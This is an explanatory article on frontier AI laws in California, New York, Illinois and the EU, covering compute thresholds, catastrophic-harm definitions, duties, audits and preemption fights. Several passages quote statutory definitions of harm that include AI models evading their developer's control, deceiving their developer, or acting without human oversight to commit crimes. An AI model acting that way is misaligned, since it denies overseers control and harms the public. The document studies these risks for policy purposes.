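# AI laws that cover only large general models and define their duties by catastrophic harm

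## How a two-stage AI rule works

Several AI laws cover only the largest general-purpose models and define their duties by catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is one of them. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to the most capable models it covers. These laws work in two steps. A *scope test* decides which models or companies the law covers, mainly by the amount of computing power used in training. A *hazard definition* then sets the kinds and scale of harm that the duties concern. These harms usually involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside human control.

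The design rests on a guess that a model able to help kill large numbers of people will also have taken a great deal of computing to train. Judging that guess requires knowing what the scope test measures.

### Training compute and how to count it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, which a computer gradually adjusts during training as it works through data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Multiplying two decimal numbers, for example, is one FLOP.

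The compute threshold counts total operations, not operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. People mix up the total and the speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024), for example, described the American threshold as a number of operations per second, which would put it far beyond any computer in existence.

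One way to count is through the hardware: multiply the speed of a chip by the time it runs and by the number of chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through the case of an NVIDIA A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. One of these running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. To reach 10^26, the figure in SB 53, a developer would need some 530,000 of them for a week or 10,000 for a year, and more in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. The other way is through the model. For the usual kind of language model, engineers reckon about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

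training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore comes to about 1.2 × 10^26.

What belongs in the total is less obvious, because training has several phases. *Pre-training* is the long first run, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model on additional data, for example to make it follow instructions or get better at chemistry. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a human or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Distillation* trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which costs much less than training the larger one.

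*Inference compute* refers to the operations a trained model performs each time it answers a prompt. A developer can get better results from the same parameters by using more inference compute per answer, such as by letting the model reason for longer or by taking the best of many attempts. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. These models are called *open-weight*, and examples include Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1.

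Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training and because fine-tuning in 2024 usually added only about 1% to the total. They also note that downstream companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep measuring. The EU's rules and SB 53, however, add the developer's later training to the original run. This is arguably safer, since Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth five to twenty times the compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

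### Why compute stands in for ability

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they count the operations used to train it because of an empirical pattern called *scaling laws*. As developers increase training compute, together with data and parameters, a model's average prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities also improve, but less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose arithmetic performance stayed close to zero and then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a decent guide to a model's overall ability but a poor guide to any particular skill, including dangerous ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as a proxy for a proxy, because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk.

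The regularity also holds best among models of the same kind. A language model and a model that predicts protein shapes use vastly different amounts of compute, and comparing their totals is a poor way to judge which is more dangerous. This is one reason to pair the compute threshold with a requirement that the model be general. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

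Compute was also a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas test scores require a model to test and user numbers require users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier bill, calls the point at which a threshold can be assessed its "determination time". The report still advises against using compute alone. It concludes that if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter to identify developers who deserve a closer look.

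### Where the figure of 10^26 comes from

The number entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined the models it covered in two ways.

The order's hazard-based test covered any "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A company planning a training run could hardly know whether the finished model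 would fit this definition, so the order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for the reporting duties. Until it did, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights, and the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until official testing guidance came out, they had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. These requirements already contained both parts of the later laws, a numerical threshold that determined who had to report and a list of hazards that determined much of what they had to report on.

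The best account of why the threshold was set at 10^26 is second-hand. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Henshall (2023) cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended the official briefing. Scharre said an official told attendees that the threshold should exclude existing models but probably cover the next generation. The research group Epoch estimated that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, was trained with about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute. Training compute was doubling every six months, so on that trend the leading models would cross the threshold in a little over a year.

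Nobody had found that danger begins at 10^26. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, defended the same figure on similar grounds. In a letter quoted by ABC News, he wrote that it excluded models that, on the evidence available at the time, lacked the ability to cause critical harm. The figure was a reasonable place to start looking, but its meaning depends on the date because it was based on what people had already tested.

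President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. Its compute threshold had nevertheless become a standard for additional scrutiny by July 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and SB 53 adopted it two months later. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high. Federal policy has since turned to selecting models by measured ability. Executive Order 14409, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to identify "covered frontier models". The framework is voluntary, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licensing.

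### Two conditions joined by "and"

In a two-stage rule, a duty applies only if the model and its developer pass the scope test and the risk or event falls under the hazard definition. A small model therefore creates no duty even if it seems dangerous, and a very large model creates none for harms outside the definition.

Whether a scope test joins its conditions with "and" or "or" affects which models it covers. An early version of Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered a model that used more than 10^26 operations *or* enough compute to perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. The final version dropped this alternative and required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations* points out that the two versions guard against opposite mistakes. The early version would have continued to cover capable models as training became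 more efficient, while the final version would have stopped covering high-compute models once they cost $100 million or less to train.

A statute may also contain duties that do not depend on both conditions. SB 53, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes one that depends only on whether a model is in scope. Any developer who releases a new frontier model (a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations) must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few other basic facts, however harmless the model is.

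### What a hazard definition does

The word "trigger" describes the scope test in these laws fairly well, because obligations begin when a training run passes a numerical threshold. It describes the definition of catastrophic risk less well, because lawmakers use such definitions for three different purposes.

A hazard definition can determine what a developer must assess and publish. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer, meaning one whose group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. These duties apply before anything dangerous happens, and the developer must assess the model even if it turns out to be safe.

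A two-stage rule can also bar a release. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Whether the ban applied would have depended on the developer's forecast, made before anyone was harmed.

A law can also require incident reports. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident triggers a duty for frontier developers to notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call this a high bar because a death, an injury or a catastrophe must already have occurred, unless a model has deceived its developer in a way that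 materially increases catastrophic risk.

The effect of leaving a harm off the list depends on what the list is used for. Under an assessment duty, nobody has to look for the omitted harm. Under a release bar, a developer can release the model despite that harm. Under a reporting duty, the government may never learn that the harm occurred.

### Where cases fall outside

The following example applies a simplified, invented rule to three invented models to show how the two steps work. The rule requires anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations to assess and publish the risk that the model will help someone kill more than 50 people with a chemical or biological weapon.

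The large chatbot has a trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens of text. The small general model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The protein-design model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

| Model and risk | Training compute | Scope test | Hazard definition | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
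| Large chatbot: could help someone make a nerve agent | 1.2 × 10^26 | Pass | Inside | Yes |
| Large chatbot: could help swindlers defraud pensioners | 1.2 × 10^26 | Pass | Outside | No |
| Small general model: could help someone make a nerve agent | 7 × 10^23 | Fail | Inside | No |
| Protein-design model: could design a new toxin | 2 × 10^22 | Fail | Inside | No |

The small general model falls below the compute threshold by a factor of about 140. That would be true even if its developer had distilled it from the large chatbot and it had retained some of the chatbot's dangerous knowledge. The protein-design model fails both the compute test and the scope test. If its training run were ten thousand times larger, it would pass the compute test but still fail the scope test, because it can only design proteins.

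The rule does not apply in these cases because the models are outside its scope. It does cover the model behind the swindlers' chatbot, but fraud against pensioners is not on its list of harms. Two further gaps concern who owes the duty and when.

A case can fall outside the rule because of who is involved. The invented rule binds whoever trained the chatbot, but not a company that builds a medical advice service on top of it or a thief who copies the weights. Tests of company size can also leave out developers of large models. A young company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but earned less than $500 million last year is exempt from most of SB 53's duties. *The California Report* expressed caution about generic company-level tests for this reason, citing DeepSeek as a small developer of influential models. It added that such tests may also cover large firms from other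 industries that are only trying AI out.

The timing of an assessment also matters. If the duty to assess a model begins at release, the developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months without any assessment. SB 53 addresses this by extending its frameworks to internal use. An assessment can also become outdated after release. Even if a developer has properly assessed an open-weight model, someone can fine-tune it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the published assessment then doesn't describe the modified model.

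A case can also fall outside the rule for several reasons at once. If a hobbyist downloads the small general model and fine-tunes it on virology papers, the rule covers neither the model nor the hobbyist, and the fine-tuning happens after the last point at which the rule would have required anyone to check.

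## What the California, New York and Illinois laws cover

The New York and Illinois laws take most of their definitions from California's SB 53. That law replaced SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. SB 1047 had a release ban, compulsory audits and an open-ended list of harms. Only the Illinois law requires audits, and none of the three laws includes the release ban or the open-ended list.

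### SB 1047, the vetoed bill

The bill would have covered any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to the text archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Developers would have estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The bill would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Neither test required the model to be general, so a very large protein-design model would in principle have counted.

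A *critical harm* was any of the following, if a covered model (or a copy or modified version of one) caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them
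- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Because of the last item, a developer who had ruled out weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models still had to ask what else might cause equally serious harm. This breadth is useful if the next disaster is one lawmakers didn't imagine, but it makes it hard for a company to tell whether it may release a product. The bill also left "mass casualties" undefined.

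The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from using it themselves for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. It set no probability at which a risk became unreasonable. For the related duty to take reasonable care, it listed factors for courts to weigh, including how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

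Before training began, the developer would also have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. If a violation harmed people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that compute cost $100 million, the first penalty could have reached $10 million.

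### The models and harms in SB 53

With SB 53, the Legislature tried to carry out the recommendations of *The California Report*. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", which is plainly true of its duties but only partly true of its definitions.

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers only *foundation models* trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, so the law excludes very large models built for a single purpose. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's cost test, which makes its scope slightly wider.

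A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training one and intends to pass the threshold. The law can therefore cover a company from the first day of a training run, months before there is a finished model to test.

The hazard definition is longer. In the text archived by AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injury, or that property damage or loss will exceed $1 billion. The way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model must contribute materially to that harm, which must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

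- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53's damage figure is twice SB 1047's, and it has no open-ended category. SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks on targets such as power grids when a model gave precise instructions for them. Under SB 53, the attack has to be the model's own conduct, without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang followed a chatbot's exact instructions to attack a power grid and caused $2 billion of damage, the case would fall outside the definition on a plain reading, because the gang was in charge throughout.

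SB 53 also does not cover every crime that an unsupervised model might commit. SB 1047 covered any offence in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, whereas SB 53 names only four crimes besides cyberattacks. If an unsupervised model deliberately burned down a factory with machinery it controlled, the equivalent human crime would be arson, which is not one of the four. The fire might still count if the model had also escaped its operator's control.

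In other respects SB 53 goes further than SB 1047, the bill it replaced. Its cyberattack provision applies to any target, rather than only to critical infrastructure. A model that evades control can meet the definition of catastrophic risk without committing any crime, provided the harm is large enough. SB 53 also replaces "mass casualties" with a definite number, "more than 50 people."

The words "single incident" may matter as much as the dollar figure. Ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each come to $2 billion, but the statute provides no test for whether they count as one incident or ten thousand. Falls in the value of company shares don't count as property loss. The statute sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability, so a developer deciding whether a one-in-a-million risk needs attention has only the words "foreseeable and material" as guidance.

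SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk from its definition of catastrophic risk. The first is risk from information publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so a military use of a frontier model can fall outside the definition whatever its scale. The third is harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

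SB 53's exclusion for public information is narrower than SB 1047's. SB 1047 excused information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from any source other than a covered model or its derivatives, so a weaker chatbot below the threshold could have counted as the public source. Under SB 53, no foundation model of any size counts. The developer of a frontier model therefore can't excuse weapons instructions by showing that a small open-weight chatbot gives the same ones, though it can by showing that a textbook does. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when the pieces of the method are scattered across many textbooks, since the model would have put them together and the law requires the information to be public in a "substantially similar form".

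### Two tiers of duties in California

SB 53 limits only some of its main duties to large developers, though summaries often present all of them that way. For example, the digest in the California Senate floor analysis describes safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports as duties of large developers.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time the model is released. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police,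 within 24 hours. It must not silence or punish employees responsible for managing catastrophic risk who report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

Large frontier developers have further duties. The $500 million revenue test for large developers includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a small laboratory in a big group can qualify even if it has no revenue of its own.

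The company's published framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law calls a *frontier AI framework*, must cover ten subjects. They include how the company defines and tests for capabilities that could make a model a catastrophic risk, and what precautions it takes in response. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models used only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.

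When a large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments at a model's release, it must disclose how involved outside evaluators were. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Staff responsible for safety must have an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

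SB 53 lets each company choose the capability levels and precautions in its framework, then requires the company to follow what it wrote. A company may well comply by following a lax framework, but it violates the law if it adopts a cautious one and breaks it. The law also leaves the decision to release a model to the company, though the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when making that decision.

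SB 53's penalties differ more between the two tiers of developer than its duties do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. Under the employee protections, however, an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size, ask for an injunction and recover attorney's fees.

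SB 53's protections for whistleblowers also cover warnings about models below the compute threshold, because the whistleblower section has its own definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore protected when warning about one of the company's smaller models, even though the company had no duty to assess that model.

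### What the drafts of SB 53 lost, and who can update it

Earlier drafts of the California law covered some models below the compute threshold, set the revenue line for large developers at $100 million and gave the attorney general power to update the definitions. The version Newsom signed has none of these provisions. A company with $300 million in revenue would have counted as a large developer under the earlier drafts, but it has only the lighter duties under the final law.

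The California Legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The law also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models.

In place of the attorney general's power, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and adopt a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders could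 check. The department reports to the Legislature, and the threshold stays at 10^26 until the Legislature amends the law.

Each year, the department reviews which models and companies California's law should cover. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the harms the law covers.

Under SB 53, the department's recommendations should also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on "foundation models at the frontier". SB 1047 would instead have had the state's Government Operations Agency reset the compute thresholds by regulation each year to cover models posing a significant risk of critical harm, after considering how much computing had gone into models reasonably likely to cause such harm. A threshold that follows the frontier will tend to rise as the leading models grow, although the models that drop below it will be no safer than before.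 If smaller models became able to do what only large ones could do previously, a threshold based on risk could fall.

SB 1047 would have let its agency change the compute threshold, measured in operations, but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would have changed only with inflation. A model had to meet both thresholds to be covered, so a dangerous model that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the compute threshold.

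### New York

Newsom's signing statement described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, especially while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. A Carnegie Endowment comparison of state bills (2025) shows that the original text would also have barred some releases.

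An early version of the New York bill on the State Senate's website defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model with a compute cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment was introduced on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

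This amendment replaced the entire original article. The definitions of foundation model, frontier model and catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word, including the three exclusions. The gang that attacks a power grid with a chatbot's instructions is outside New York's definition for the same reason. The new article has no release ban. It also replaces the compute-spending test with a revenue test, a change that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the class of large developers. A company that spends $200 million on training before it earns much now belongs to the lighter tier.

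New York's law differs from California's mostly in administration. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 omits the words "in detail". A large frontier developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to a registration than a licence, since the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

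The office that receives these statements is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, but the act gives it no express power to change the compute threshold or the list of harms. From 2028, its annual report must include any updates it recommends to the act. These could include changes to the hazard definition, which California's yearly review does not cover.

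The larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large frontier developers, as in California. The New York article has no whistleblower protections. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same core template as the California and New York laws. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same thresholds, listed harms and exclusions as California's law. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three laws were intentionally coordinated.

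Illinois adds an outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's outcome. The auditor must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety and gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents at the developer's premises and take no copies.

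The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for frameworks, disclosures and truthful statements. The auditor also explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An Illinois audit can catch a company that promised to run certain tests and skipped them. This improves on California's arrangement, in which the state mostly relies on what developers and their employees disclose. But the auditor has no mandate to decide whether a model is safe or whether the company promised enough. An Illinois auditor mostly checks the company against its own framework, while SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with a law that included a duty of reasonable care and a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

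The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, starting with disclosure statements and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The framework and audit requirements begin in 2028. Developers may satisfy the whole act by complying with a designated federal regime, but only if that regime requires comparable outside audits. California and New York allow a federal substitute only for incident reports.

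The engrossed version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website contains the employee protections and the penalties. The protections cover only warnings about frontier models, whereas California's also cover warnings about the risks of a developer's smaller models. The penalties match New York's and again apply only to large frontier developers. The bill also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago and other cities cannot add their own rules.

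| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models | Any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | General models above 10^26 operations | As California | As California |
| Who has the heavier duties | One tier for all developers | Developers with group revenue above $500 million | As California | As California |
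| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for most listed harms, $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | As California | As California |
| Open-ended harms | Yes | No | No | No |
| Release ban | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
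| Who can move the compute threshold | State agency | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can *preempt* state laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Two attempts to pass such a statute for AI had failed by April 2026 (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

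President Trump tried another route with Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, which relies on executive powers that could lead the government to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. According to Dunne's paper, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to narrow or roll back legislation. The order had much less effect on the frontier model laws. California kept SB 53, Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following summer.

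In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would preempt state regulation. Hayden reports that the administration defended it by citing the danger of "woke" state laws, with the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI law as examples. The label doesn't suit the RAISE Act, whose listed harms are weapons, crimes by unsupervised models and loss of control. It fits Colorado's law better because that law deals with discrimination.

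In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into statute (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Dunne reads the draft as also making the three states' regime federal, so it would suspend the state laws while applying much of their content nationwide. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

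More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

Opponents of preemption have focused on who has the authority to override state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal move since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, which leaves Congress free to act, as Broadband Breakfast reported in late November in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written a month after the midterm elections, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

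## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice cover

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is much broader than the American laws. Most of it covers AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants. The Act sorts these systems by how risky their use is. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed rules of this kind in 2021. The EU's governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose AI *models*, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that the Parliament's research service updates. That chapter contains the two-stage rule.

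The safety duties in this chapter apply to a provider only if its model is general-purpose and poses *systemic risk*. A *provider* is a company, based anywhere, that develops a model or has one developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

### Which models are general-purpose

The act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. The act itself gives no number for how general a model must be.

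According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines it adopted in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. That much computation is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large data set. By the usual formula for training compute, the data set would have about 17 trillion tokens.

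The rule has exceptions in both directions. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' example of a model that passes 10^23 and generates text but isn't general-purpose, because it can only transcribe speech, which is a narrow set of tasks. A model below 10^23 can still count if it is versatile enough. A model that outputs only protein or DNA sequences doesn't meet the rule of thumb at any size. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

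Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. None of these duties requires providers to check whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

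A provider can put a model on the market without selling it. The Commission counts internal use if the process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that built a general-purpose model and used it to assess European borrowers would therefore qualify. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only for its own research probably would not.

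### The presumption above 10^25

Under the act, systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*).

The table compares four models against this threshold and the American one, which is ten times higher. Three are the invented models from the earlier example, and the fourth is a mid-sized chatbot with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

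| Invented model | Training compute | General-purpose in the EU? | Systemic risk presumed in the EU? | Frontier model in the three states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | 2 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Small general model | 7 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Mid-sized chatbot | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large chatbot | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Europe, the provider of the small general model must supply documentation but not a safety assessment. The provider of the mid-sized chatbot has safety duties in Europe but none under the American laws, because the European threshold is lower.

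The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that has planned a large enough training run may therefore have to give notice before the run ends.

When giving notice, the provider may contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not pose such a risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider of the mid-sized chatbot might show, for instance, that the chatbot scores far below the leading models on tests of biology, hacking and autonomous work. The provider bears the burden of proof, and contesting the presumption does not suspend its duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it rejects them, the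 duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

The legal standard refers to "the most advanced models", a group that changed between 2023 and 2026, but the compute threshold has stayed at 10^25 floating-point operations. As ordinary training runs grow, more models that are far from the frontier pass the threshold, and each of their providers must either take on the safety duties or argue that they should not apply.

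The Commission can fix this without new legislation. Article 51 directs it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

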